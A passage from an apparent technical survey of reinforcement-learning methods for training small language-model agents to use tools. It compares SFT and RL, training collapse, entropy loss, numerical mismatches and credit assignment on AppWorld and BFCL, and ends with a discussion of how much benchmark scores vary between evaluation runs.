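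Off-policy supervision and hints failed on both models. When all seven of the policy's rollouts fail, the added reference solution is the only success and gets a large advantage, so the update pushes the policy strongly towards text it would rarely have generated. Hints cause a similar mismatch, because the policy generated its actions with the hint in context but the update treats them as if the hint had been absent. Hao and colleagues measured much higher KL divergence with these methods than in ordinary RL and attribute the difference to this mismatch.

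Alternating RL with SFT worked on both models. Each round of SFT can repair the tool-call format before the damage spreads, but it also means that RL runs for fewer updates at a time. The 1.5B model had RL rounds of 50, 100 and 150 updates. The 1.7B model had rounds of 50, 50 and 100, for a total of 200 updates, compared with 300 in the standard configuration. Hao and colleagues tabulate only final checkpoints, so if a GRPO run peaked early and then collapsed, its peak score would not appear. Part of the advantage of alternating may therefore come from stopping before a collapse.

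It is also unclear whether the reflections help. Compared with erroneous trajectory supervision, they raised the 1.5B model's score by 5.75 points but lowered the 1.7B model's by 3.75, leaving it slightly below SFT alone. Each score has a standard error of around two points from the choice of test tasks, and Hao and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They write that direct RL "often" collapses but don't say how many runs collapsed.

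The Qwen3 results have a further problem. Qwen3 models normally write a block of reasoning before they act. Hao and colleagues turned this off during RL by putting an empty reasoning block before each action, but their SFT examples had no such block. They think this mismatch caused the collapse after SFT. They also say they removed the block when computing updates. If it was missing from the model's context, the updates were computed on a different prompt from the one the policy had answered, which could have destabilized plain GRPO as well.

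### What survives a collapse

Hao and colleagues argue that the collapsed model can still use tools, but that the broken format hides this. They tested the 1.5B models on ACEBench, another set of tool-use tasks, using both the Qwen call format from training and ACEBench's own format.

| Training of the 1.5B model | ACEBench's format | Training format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 26.0 | 31.6 |
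| GRPO only | 24.75 | 0 |
| SFT on BFCL only | 0 | 24.1 |
| SFT on BFCL, then GRPO | 0 | 6.5 |
| Off-policy supervision | 25.75 | 23.2 |
| Hint-based guidance | 22.5 | 0 |
| Erroneous trajectory supervision | 8.75 | 21.6 |
| Process reflection supervision | 12.0 | 25.8 |

After GRPO, the model scored zero in the training format but almost as well as before in ACEBench's format. The collapse hadn't erased its earlier ability, and a different prompt could still bring it out. This doesn't show that GRPO taught the model anything, because the trained model scored no higher than the untrained one.

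We also learn little about long tasks from this test. In ACEBench's format, the untrained model failed every multi-turn task and scored only on simpler ones, so it had no multi-turn ability in that format for the collapse to hide.

By contrast, the SFT model did reasonably well in the training format but scored zero in ACEBench's own format, even on tasks that need only one function. Hao and colleagues call this problem format overfitting. On ACEBench, no trained model beat the untrained one overall in either format, including those whose BFCL scores had improved.

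*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives better evidence that a score can fall almost to zero while the ability remains. RL cut a model's score on BFCL tasks that require two calls in the same message from 69.5% to 0.5%. The trained model's calls were valid, but it usually made only one per message. In 95 of the 96 cases examined, it made the missing call in the next step. Its training environment had always returned a result after each call, so it had learned to make one call and wait. Training also raised its score on multi-turn base tasks from 34% to 58%.

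### Whether to imitate before reinforcement learning

In the study by Hao and colleagues, SFT prevented the collapse for the 1.5B model. Whether the SFT used BFCL's solutions or ToolACE's made no difference to the final score, which suggests that SFT helped mainly by giving the model practice with the format, not by teaching it about BFCL tasks. For Qwen3-1.7B, SFT raised the score early in RL, but the model later collapsed.

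Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, got much better results from the same Qwen3-1.7B. They built 85 simulated environments with 842 tools, trained on conversations in those environments, and used BFCL only for testing. Their reward gives partial credit for matching the reference calls and for reaching the right final state, and penalizes needlessly long sequences of calls. These are their BFCL multi-turn scores, in percent:

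| Model | Untrained | RL only | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.75 | 18.33 | 23.25 | 28.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.50 | 41.38 | 44.25 | 48.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.25 | 44.35 | 46.50 | 49.00 |

SFT followed by RL gave the best score at every model size, and SFT alone beat RL alone. Xu, Wang and colleagues conclude that starting with SFT remains important for stable training. However, their runs with RL alone didn't collapse and improved BFCL scores at all three sizes, although the 8B model's score on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, fell by about three points.

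The table also doesn't show that SFT makes later RL more effective. RL added more after SFT than without it for the 1.7B model (5.1 points versus 1.6), but less for the 4B model (4.3 versus 7.9) and, by a smaller margin, the 8B model. Much of the combined method's lead may come from the extra training data, since SFT used 1,622 conversations and RL used 953. *EnvScaler* (2026), which also trains Qwen3 models in synthetic environments, likewise found that direct RL works but gains less than SFT followed by RL, and that its gains depend strongly on model size.

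*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) compared direct RL with RL after SFT for an agent that answers questions by searching. Direct RL sometimes collapsed into garbled, unusable calls, which never happened after SFT, but both approaches reached about the same final accuracy.

### Where imitation did harm

On AppWorld, SFT can destroy most of the ability that RL needs to build on. In *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge*, Ding, Xin and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tried several versions of SFT on Qwen3.5-4B before training it with SGCD, their method for giving some tokens of a rollout more credit than others. They tested the results on 177 AppWorld tasks from both test sets.

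| Version | Training data | Tasks completed | TGC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | none | 28 of 177 | 15.8% |
| First SFT | 770 single steps | 2 of 177 | 1.1% |
| Second SFT | 4,288 single steps | 1 of 177 | 0.6% |
| Third SFT | 393 whole rollouts | the model got stuck in loops | no score |

The fine-tuned models became better at predicting the next token of the example rollouts but much worse at completing tasks. Neither more examples nor training on whole rollouts helped. Ding and colleagues therefore started RL from the model before fine-tuning, and ordinary GRPO raised its test-normal TGC from 23.8% to 42.9%.

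No RL run started from the damaged models, so RL might have repaired them. The repair would have been slow at best, because very few groups contain both successes and failures at a success rate of 1%.

The result agrees with what the LOOP team found when it trained a model to imitate AppWorld's reference solutions. SFT can still help on AppWorld, since the LOOP team's model improved by imitating its own successful rollouts. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) starts its AppWorld RL from Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on successful rollouts from a DeepSeek model. It halved the learning rate because AppWorld provided far fewer examples than the study's other environments.

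In the same paper, Ding and colleagues used SFT successfully on τ³-airline, a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 43.8% of attempts, and GRPO raised this to 58.3%. For SFT, they used 7,927 rollouts from a stronger model and chose an intermediate checkpoint based on its loss on separate validation tasks and checks of its rollouts. They don't say why SFT worked here and failed on AppWorld, but the amount of data and the choice of checkpoint are likely reasons.

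SFT can also hurt performance on BFCL. *ToolRL* (2025) found that GRPO scored higher when applied directly to a Qwen2.5 model than when applied after SFT, although PPO generally did better after SFT. The fine-tuned models earned more reward in training but scored worse on the benchmarks. The paper attributes the lower scores to memorization and overfitting.

The RL that follows can also be the problem. In *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base scored lower on BFCL's multi-turn tasks after ordinary GRPO than after SFT alone. With Qwen2.5-3B, the paper's own variant of GRPO averaged 6.2%, compared with 8.7% for SFT alone. These are averages over three runs, which makes them stronger evidence than most of the comparisons above. Any test of an SFT start should therefore report the SFT model's own score so that readers can tell whether the RL helped.

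### Which examples, and which format

Part of the disagreement comes from the SFT examples. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), SFT on uncleaned data lowered a model's score on one group of BFCL's single-turn tasks by 57 points. Its score on multi-turn base tasks rose by 9.5 points, so that score alone would not have shown the damage. Cleaning the data brought the single-turn score back to within 3.3 points of the untrained model's.

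Correct examples can also teach a poor strategy. *ASTER* (2026), which trains models to use tools within long chains of reasoning, compared several SFT datasets. When the examples contained few tool calls, the model learned to use tools only for shallow checks, and RL after this SFT did no better than RL alone.

The format in the examples may also compete with one that the model learned earlier. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaVT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to analyse videos with tools. The model's format was nearly perfect when it always chose the most probable token. But when the trainer sampled tokens at random for GRPO, the model soon went back to a different tool-call marker and often left out closing markers. Its format score then averaged about 0.1 out of 1.

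Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on the alternative marker, and during RL it used the original marker more often, so neither marker was simply the model's default. SFT had made one format more likely without removing the other, and random sampling brought the other back. An ordinary format reward wasn't enough to fix this, so they also inserted the opening reasoning marker automatically and rewarded the model for closing the markers it opened. This raised the format score to a peak of 0.64.

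An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, kept a nearly perfect format under the same training but made no tool calls. Ding and colleagues found something similar on τ³-airline when they trained a model to match the outputs of a better-informed copy of itself. The trained model answered 91.7% of the information requests correctly but completed none of the tasks that required changing a booking. A trainer who monitors only whether calls are valid would miss a model that makes no calls.

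Instead of SFT, Lu and colleagues start with a stage of RL that rewards only valid calls. The reward is the share of steps with correct formatting plus the share of recognized calls with valid arguments, or zero if the agent makes no calls. They move on to rewarding progress on the tasks only when the validation score has levelled off and the updates are stable. This approach needs no example rollouts, so the model can't memorize solutions. It also separates format practice from the task reward, whereas Bespoke Labs combined the two throughout training.

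Some training in the format before full RL is probably worthwhile for a small model that rarely writes a valid call. SFT is risky for a model that already completes a fair share of tasks, as Qwen3.5-4B did on AppWorld. A team can check the result with little compute by running the fine-tuned model on development tasks before starting RL, using the same random sampling that RL will use.

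## Slow drift of the policy over long training

Policy drift is slower and harder to notice than a collapse of the tool-call format. The agent still writes valid calls and its training reward stays high, but over dozens of updates its score on other tasks levels off or declines.

Small task pools make drift likely, because trainers revisit the same tasks many times. Pu and colleagues used all 90 AppWorld training tasks in every update. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, went through their AppWorld tasks 75 times and their BFCL tasks 50 times. Once the policy has mastered most of the pool, the few tasks that still give a signal determine nearly every change to the weights, and the reward does not preserve the policy's behaviour on other tasks.

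Researchers reported instability before they had good explanations for it. In 2025, many of Bespoke Labs' training runs on 100 BFCL tasks ended with the model producing gibberish. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several search agents from the same period whose GRPO training collapsed, while PPO stayed comparatively stable. Researchers have since proposed quite different causes, some of which produce the same patterns in the training logs.

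### Loss of entropy

The clearest example on AppWorld comes from training CANOPY's recipe with and without its KL penalty. The two runs learned almost identically until about update 70. Then the entropy of the run without the penalty collapsed to 0.038 by update 90, compared with 0.217 in the full recipe. Without the penalty, TGC on the development tasks stopped at 81.6%, while the full recipe reached 87.3%. The run without the penalty also finished 7 points lower on test-normal.

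The training reward was a poor warning sign, at 0.984 without the penalty and 0.997 with it. The gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss on a batch changes with the weights, was a much clearer one, at about 47,000 without the penalty and 0.014 with it. Like CANOPY's other ablations, these are single runs, so the 7 points are a rough estimate of the penalty's effect.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary updates tend to lower entropy. Suppose an agent choosing between two calls picks the first 90% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If the first call leads to success and an update raises its probability to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20. If the second call leads to success and its probability rises from 10% to 15%, entropy rises to 0.42. When a call leads to failure, the effect on entropy is reversed.

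For a policy $\pi$ in state $s$, the expected change in entropy is roughly

$$\Delta H(s) \propto -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\,L(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $A$ is the advantage of action $a$ and $L$ is its log-probability minus the average log-probability in that state. Entropy falls when the actions that the policy already prefers tend to be the ones with positive advantages. This is normal for a reasonably good base model, so some loss of entropy is simply learning. It becomes a problem when the policy stops trying alternatives before it has found the better ones. The formula assumes a small update and ignores the way that changing one action's probability can affect the others through shared weights.

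Petrenko and colleagues then compared algorithms on AppWorld, training with each one three times. The table shows the average TGC on test-normal and the change in entropy since the start of training, both at the checkpoint with the best development score.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-8B TGC | Entropy change | Qwen3-32B TGC | Entropy change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO | 53 | +4% | 77 | −36% |
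| GRPO | 46 | −64% | 67 | −57% |
| LOOP | 40 | −53% | 66 | −60% |
| GSPO | 56 | +2% | 69 | −14% |
| DAPO | 51 | +40% | 73 | +298% |
| REPO-R | 49 | −9% | 73 | +7% |
| ADAPO | 53 | −2% | 78 | +102% |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole rollouts instead of single tokens. DAPO clips increases in probability at 28% and decreases at 20%, which lets the probability of rare but successful tokens rise further. A token with a probability of 0.10 can rise to 0.128, compared with 0.12 under the usual symmetric clip.

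The team developed the last two algorithms, REPO-R and ADAPO. REPO-R modifies GRPO's advantages when entropy is below its starting value, so that rare tokens are reinforced more after a success and penalized less after a failure. ADAPO is DAPO with an upper clipping limit that varies between 20% and 32%, rising when entropy is too low and falling when it is too high.

GRPO and LOOP lost more than half of their entropy and had the two lowest scores at both model sizes. But with Qwen3-32B, RLOO lost a third of its entropy and still scored 4 points higher than DAPO, whose entropy quadrupled. Comparing each of the team's algorithms with the one it modifies tests entropy control more directly. REPO-R beat GRPO by 3 points on the smaller model and 6 on the larger, while ADAPO beat DAPO by 2 and 5. Repeated runs typically varied by 1 to 4 points, so entropy control probably helps, but less than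 the raw correlation between entropy and score suggests.

CANOPY's ablations also show that entropy is a limited predictor of score. Pu and colleagues note that final entropy ranks their runs almost exactly as the scores do, but the run with eight rollouts per task ended with much higher entropy than the run without a KL penalty (0.156 against 0.038) and still scored lower (63.1% against 72.5%).

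Low entropy may be more harmful when training continues on a new task. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B first on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, and tried the reverse order. In both cases, the GRPO models did poorly in the second stage, while the models trained with DAPO or REPO-R still explored and improved.

Whether an algorithm preserves entropy also depends on the base model, so a team can't assume that a result from one model will hold on another. With Qwen2.5-32B on AppWorld, LOOP and GRPO avoided the rapid loss of entropy, but RLOO did not.

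Papers also disagree about whether to use a KL penalty. LOOP and DAPO leave it out, partly because earlier work found that it limits how much the policy can learn. Pu and colleagues accept that this can work with plenty of fresh data, but argue that it is dangerous when the policy sees the same tasks repeatedly. They made the penalty a hundred times stronger for software repair than for AppWorld, so the right strength depends on the setting. Nobody seems to have compared a KL penalty with direct entropy control in the same AppWorld recipe.

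### Learning from outdated rollouts

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so many trainers make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from an older version of the policy. GRPO's ratio and clip are meant to deal with this.

When Pu and colleagues split each batch in half and made one update from each half, the score on test-normal dropped from 79.5% to 62.1%, the largest loss in any of their ablations. Entropy ended at 0.036, almost the same as in the run without a KL penalty.

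Judging by the logs, the rollouts were hardly outdated. The clip affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens, and the KL divergence between the old and new policies averaged only 0.00016. Splitting the batch also doubled the number of updates, from 90 to 180, and made each one noisier because it used half as many rollouts. It changed the optimizer's behaviour too, since the optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients. Pu and colleagues say they can't attribute the loss to outdated data alone. Because the measured difference between the policies was so small, the extra and noisier updates seem at least as likely an explanation as outdated data.

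Petrenko and colleagues' comparison of RLOO and LOOP gives some independent evidence. Both methods use the same advantage, but RLOO makes one update from the whole batch, while LOOP goes through the batch twice in smaller pieces. RLOO scored 13 points higher with Qwen3-8B and 11 points higher with Qwen3-32B, averaged over three runs. But with Qwen2.5-32B, LOOP scored higher, 75% to 72%. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the rollouts' age from the effects of the number and size of the updates.

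One update per batch is a sensible default for Qwen3 models on AppWorld, although exactly why it works is unclear. It slows training because generation has to wait for each update to finish, and each update has to wait for the slowest rollouts. Larger training systems often run generation and updates in parallel, which makes slightly outdated data unavoidable.

### How the loss counts long rollouts

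The standard GRPO objective averages the loss within each rollout before averaging across rollouts. If one successful rollout has 5,000 tokens and another has 20,000, both get the same total weight, so each token in the longer one counts a quarter as much.

Pu and colleagues argue that this steers the policy towards short attempts. Longer rollouts often contain the behaviour an AppWorld agent most needs, such as noticing an error, rereading the documentation and trying a different call. CANOPY therefore pools the tokens of all rollouts and weights them equally. Averaging by rollout instead lowered the test-normal score by 5.4 points and left entropy at 0.140, about a third below the full recipe's.

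The effect is much smaller than that of splitting the batch. The averaging rule also changes the penalty on failures, because when each token counts equally, a long failed rollout influences the update more than a short one. This can cause a different problem in agents that choose when to use a tool.

### Two programs, two slightly different policies

Even with one update per batch, the policy that generates the rollouts may differ slightly from the one the trainer updates. Most teams use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute the updates. Pu and colleagues, for example, use SGLang for generation and Megatron for training. The two programs load the same weights but do the arithmetic differently, and the results can also depend on how many requests a program handles at once. A token that the generator draws with probability 0.30 might therefore have probability 0.31 in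 the trainer.

Petrenko and colleagues use the training program to recompute the probability of every generated token before they update the model. This lets them measure accurately how far the update moves the policy, but the generator still drew the tokens from slightly different probabilities.

In the main run logged by Pu and colleagues, the clip never took effect and the measured divergence was exactly zero at all 90 updates. The generator and the trainer are separate programs and would be very unlikely to compute identical probabilities for so many tokens, so the trainer was almost certainly comparing its own probabilities with themselves. The zeros confirm that there was one update per batch, but they are not evidence that the generator and the trainer agreed.

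The number format affects the size of this gap. Most language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent very large and very small numbers but has low precision. FP16 is also 16-bit, but it has a smaller range and three more bits of precision. Petrenko and colleagues found that training in FP16 greatly reduced the gap between the two programs.

They also found that common training software, by default, rounds each log-probability to BF16 before computing the ratio that the clip uses. A token with a probability of 0.7% has a log-probability of about −5, where neighbouring BF16 values are 1/32 apart, so two roundings can change the ratio by up to about 3%.

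The errors go both ways, but on average they make the ratio slightly too large. Tokens with rising probabilities then reach the upper limit too early, and tokens with falling probabilities reach the lower limit too late. This works against DAPO, which gives the probabilities of rare successful tokens more room to rise. By the paper's formula, the average bias is under 0.01% for the token above, and rounding changes the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. It's therefore unclear whether this bias alone can explain a large effect.

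Together, the two fixes still had a large effect. When Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld with DAPO, average entropy over three runs collapsed under the default settings. With FP16 training and unrounded log-probabilities, it rose rapidly, as expected from DAPO's design. The team also repeated the original LOOP training of Qwen2.5-32B with similar settings and the numerical fixes. The best checkpoints scored about 7 points higher than the original on test-normal and 9 points higher on test-challenge. The fixes are the most likely reason, although the team did not rerun LOOP without them.

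Some of the entropy loss in earlier papers may therefore have come from rounding rather than the algorithms. Two algorithms are also hard to compare if they ran in different software.

A third numerical error mainly affects tokens the model is almost certain to produce. When a token's probability is above about 0.9999999, the computer can round the remaining probability to zero, so the update for that token disappears while the updates for its alternatives remain. The error affected 30% to 40% of the tokens, many of them chat-format markers or programming syntax. Petrenko and colleagues corrected it, but saw much less benefit from this fix than from the other two.

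### Correct actions that become less likely

Deng and colleagues studied search agents, which answer questions by sending queries to a search engine and reading the results. They found that training updates often make successful rollouts less probable, the opposite of their purpose. They call this effect *lazy likelihood displacement*.

In one GRPO run, the probability of correct rollouts barely changed at first, even though the reward was rising. Between updates 60 and 120, the probability fell slowly while the reward continued to improve. It then dropped sharply, the gradient norm exploded and the run collapsed.

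The explanation starts with the fact that failed rollouts contain many good steps. By update 140, about 60% of the failed rollouts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful one. GRPO discourages these searches along with the rest of the rollout. The successful rollouts should make up for this, but two things can prevent it:

- When the policy gave the failed text a low probability, the push against that text is stronger.
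- When failed and successful text look similar to the model, lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other, because both depend on the same weights.

Search results make the problem worse because the model did not generate them. Its confidence drops in the text it generates after this unfamiliar material, and drops further with each round of searching. Lower confidence leads to stronger negative updates, which lower confidence again.

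To test this more directly, Deng and colleagues applied a single GRPO update to the policy at various stages of training, measured the change in the probability of the correct rollouts, and then restored the weights. They used the first 50 training questions and discarded those whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. Between updates 120 and 140, the correct rollouts became less probable on more than half of the questions.

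The effect on entropy is the opposite of what happened in CANOPY's failed runs. Entropy rose slowly and then sharply before the collapse, because the policy spread its probability over more and more unlikely tokens. Answer length and the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant, so neither would have given a warning. Eventually the model wrote random nonsense. The gibberish that Bespoke Labs saw on BFCL may have had the same cause, but that is a guess.

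The remedy, called LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes a whole action less probable and applies it only to the tokens responsible for the drop. It prevented the collapse and improved the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks relative to GRPO, by 45% for Qwen2.5-3B and 37% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Nobody has shown likelihood displacement on AppWorld or BFCL. The conditions for it probably exist there, since a failed AppWorld rollout usually includes correct logins and searches. But entropy fell in the AppWorld runs that deteriorated without a KL penalty or with a split batch, so likelihood displacement was probably not the main cause.

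### Credit that turns against tool calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes another way useful actions get blamed for failures. The study trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve mathematics problems with the option of running Python code. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. It kept using Python at about the same rate, but a growing share of its code failed to run.

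The study used a version of GRPO that averages reward over steps instead of rollouts. In a group with three successful rollouts of two steps each and one failed rollout of six steps, six steps come from successes and six from the failure, so the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Every token in a successful rollout then gets an advantage of +1, and every token in the failed one gets −1.

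Now suppose the tool calls contain 20 tokens per step in the successes and 30 in the failure. The successful calls have 120 tokens in total, and the failed rollout's calls have 180. The combined credit for tool calls is therefore 120 − 180 = −60, even though three of the four rollouts succeeded. In general, for a group with $M$ steps and $N$ tokens written by the model, the credit per token is

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\right)$$

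where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over steps, and $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per step in successful and failed rollouts. The credit is negative whenever failed rollouts have more tool-call tokens per step.

The effect is stronger because the agent tends to try again when its code fails, so failed rollouts contain more calls, and any good repair among them is penalized equally. Giving every token equal weight strengthens the effect further by increasing the influence of long failures. In 73.6% of batches, this changed the overall credit for tool calls from positive to negative.

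The same averaging rule helped CANOPY, and the difference in results may come from the tasks. A mathematics agent can answer without Python, but an AppWorld agent can't do anything without calling functions. Long rollouts in mathematics also often mean the agent is stuck, whereas in AppWorld they may reflect a long task. This explanation is untested, because nobody has measured the credit for tool calls on AppWorld or BFCL, or compared the two averaging rules across both kinds of task.

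The study's remedy, transition-aware credit assignment (TACA), has three parts:

- If the average advantage of the tool-call tokens in a group is negative, TACA raises all of them by the same amount until the average is zero.
- It compares the rewards of rollouts with and without tools on the same problem, and adjusts the tokens that open a tool call or a direct answer accordingly.
- It stores tool calls from successful rollouts and trains the model to imitate them later.

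TACA raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 39.9% to 43.5% for the 3B model. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 1.5B model's success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. Removing any one part of TACA lowered the 1.5B model's mathematics average by about 3 points, so the credit correction and the imitation of earlier successes both seem to matter. The imitation resembles the alternation of RL and SFT that stabilized small models on BFCL.

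### What a convergence guarantee is worth

In theoretical work, Hu, Fu and colleagues show that GRPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy on tasks with several steps, even under ideal conditions. They propose SeeUPO, an algorithm that does have this guarantee under those conditions.

A weakness of GRPO is that it uses the same average as the baseline for every step. In the dinner task from the first section, a quarter of the rollouts succeeded, so the baseline was 0.25. Once the agent has paid Alice twice, it can no longer succeed, and a fair baseline for its later steps would be zero. Once it has found the right Alice and the right amount, a fair baseline might be 0.8. The errors from using 0.25 throughout cancel on average if the trainer makes one plain update from fresh rollouts, but not in the clipped objective, which allows several updates from the same rollouts.

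SeeUPO treats each step as if a different agent had made the decision, and it updates the steps in order from last to first. The update to an earlier step can therefore take into account the policy's new behaviour at later steps. To do this, SeeUPO multiplies each rollout's advantage by a factor that measures how much more or less likely the updated policy is to take the later steps than the old policy was.

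Hu, Fu and colleagues prove that this procedure never lowers the expected reward and that, in the limit, it reaches the best possible policy. The proof assumes that the advantages are accurate, that every update finds the best policy within the allowed range, and that each step has its own policy. In practice, SeeUPO estimates advantages from eight rollouts, makes ordinary gradient updates and uses one set of weights for all steps. The team acknowledges the shared weights and argues that a large model can still behave differently at different steps. This is plausible, but the proof still does not cover the algorithm they ran.

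The measured gains were large. The table gives average success rates over four attempts per task, in percent.

| Training | AppWorld, Qwen2.5-14B | AppWorld, Qwen3-14B | BFCL, Qwen2.5-14B | BFCL, Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 4.8 | 20.2 | 25.5 | 40.3 |
| PPO | 40.8 | 35.1 | 44.8 | 43.8 |
| GRPO | 35.5 | 40.4 | 46.3 | 44.5 |
| GSPO | 24.1 | 32.9 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| SeeUPO | 50.9 | 63.6 | 55.3 | 58.0 |

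GRPO and GSPO collapsed during training with Qwen2.5-14B on AppWorld, while SeeUPO remained stable in all four settings. Each SeeUPO update took about 1.5 times as long as a GRPO update.

The AppWorld scores correspond to whole numbers of successes on 57 tasks, so they almost certainly come from the development set. The agents had only ten steps per task, compared with an average of 42.5 in CANOPY's training. The scores are therefore not comparable with other teams' test-normal results. Hu, Fu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, but SeeUPO's 23-point lead over GRPO with Qwen3-14B on AppWorld is too large to be explained by the selection of test tasks alone.

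Their other experiments cast doubt on whether the guarantee explains this lead. According to the theory, dividing all the advantages in a batch by the same number does not change the best policy. But on AppWorld, Qwen3-14B scored 39.9% without this division and 63.6% with it. Dividing by a different number for each group, as GRPO does, breaks the guarantee but still gave 62.4%. Practical matters such as the size of the updates evidently mattered much more than whether the proof applied.

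The order of the updates also mattered. Updating from the first step to the last gave 56.1%, and a random order gave 33.3%. This fits the idea that later steps should improve first, although the difference between the first two orders comes from single runs on a small set of tasks.

The comparison does not include RLOO, an important competitor to SeeUPO. Hu, Fu and colleagues prove that the kind of update RLOO uses converges if the trainer does not discount later rewards. They still list RLOO as having no convergence guarantee on multi-step tasks, because they consider this condition hard to satisfy there. But a single undiscounted reward at the end of a rollout, which is common in AppWorld training, seems to meet it. RLOO was also among the best algorithms in Petrenko and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 models. Without RLOO as a baseline, it's hard to tell how much of SeeUPO's advantage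 comes from updating the steps in reverse order.

### Telling the causes apart

Falling entropy is the most common warning sign on AppWorld, but a missing KL penalty, several updates per batch, averaging by rollout and rounding errors can each cause it. A team usually has to change one setting and train again to find out which is responsible.

Other signs are more specific in combination. A sudden rise in the gradient norm can accompany either a missing KL penalty or likelihood displacement, but entropy falls in the first case and rises in the second. Rising entropy alone may be harmless, since DAPO can cause it even with correct numerical settings. If more tool calls fail while the agent uses tools as often as before, reading some of the failed calls can help identify the cause. Broken markers suggest format collapse, while well-formed calls with bad code fit the credit problem better.

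| Possible cause | Sign in the logs | Tested remedy | Tested on | Other causes with the same sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No KL penalty on a small task pool | Entropy near zero; very large gradient norm; development score stalls | Small KL penalty | AppWorld | Falling entropy: the next three rows. Large gradients: likelihood displacement |
| Several updates per batch | Falling entropy; some clipped tokens | One update from the whole batch | AppWorld | Falling entropy: no KL penalty, averaging by rollout, rounding |
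| Averaging the loss by rollout | Moderate fall in entropy | Equal weight for every token | AppWorld | Falling entropy: no KL penalty, several updates, rounding |
| Rounding, and mismatch between generator and trainer | Different probabilities for the same token in the two programs; falling entropy | FP16 training; unrounded log-probabilities | AppWorld | Falling entropy: the three rows above |
| Likelihood displacement | Correct rollouts become less probable while reward rises; later, entropy and gradient norm shoot up | LLDS | Search-based question answering | Large gradients: no KL penalty. Rising entropy: DAPO's clip |
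| Negative credit for tool calls | More calls fail although tool use is steady | TACA | Mathematics, coding and WebShop | Failing calls: collapse of the tool-call format |
| No convergence guarantee | No specific sign | SeeUPO | AppWorld and BFCL | Any unstable run could fit |

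## How much the score of one fixed model varies

Many of the differences between training recipes in the last three sections were between two and six points. Testing one checkpoint again, with no further training, can also move its score by a few points. A fixed model's score depends on three things besides its ability:

- *Sampling.* The model draws its tokens at random, so it can complete a task in one run and fail it in the next.
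- *Tasks.* The benchmark contains one particular set of tasks, and an equally good set would have given a different score.
- *Set-up.* The tester chooses the system prompt, the format of the history and the interaction budget.

An evaluation rerun, which repeats the same test on the same model, shows only the effect of sampling.

### Repeating the same test

Liu and colleagues tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on BFCL, each with ten random seeds that affected only the test. Single-turn scores barely changed, but multi-turn scores deviated by up to about 3 points. An early difference between two runs can change the next call, and the runs then differ more with each step.

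Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the same effect on a much larger scale on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a reported fault in real software. They ran each of 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two sampling settings ten times, for 60,000 rollouts in all. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

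When the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A new recipe with no effect would still appear to gain 2 points or more in about one comparison in six.

Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the draws are, to 0 did not reduce any of the six standard deviations. At temperature 0 they were between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and three exceeded 1.5. The model always picks the most probable token at this setting, but runs can still differ because small rounding differences sometimes change which token is most probable. These rounding differences depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling.

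In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "search" and the other with "check". The "search" run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the "check" run searched the whole directory and succeeded. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks also switched between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0.

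Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model trained by RL, scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A model that succeeds on a task 60% of the time might always succeed or always fail at temperature 0. Repeated runs then give the same result, but the score depends more on which tasks are in the test. The same should be true of an agent that has lost most of its entropy in training.

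### Intraclass correlation

Reruns usually change a score less than one might expect, because agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so any differences between runs came from the other 35.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting this pattern as an *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

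$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

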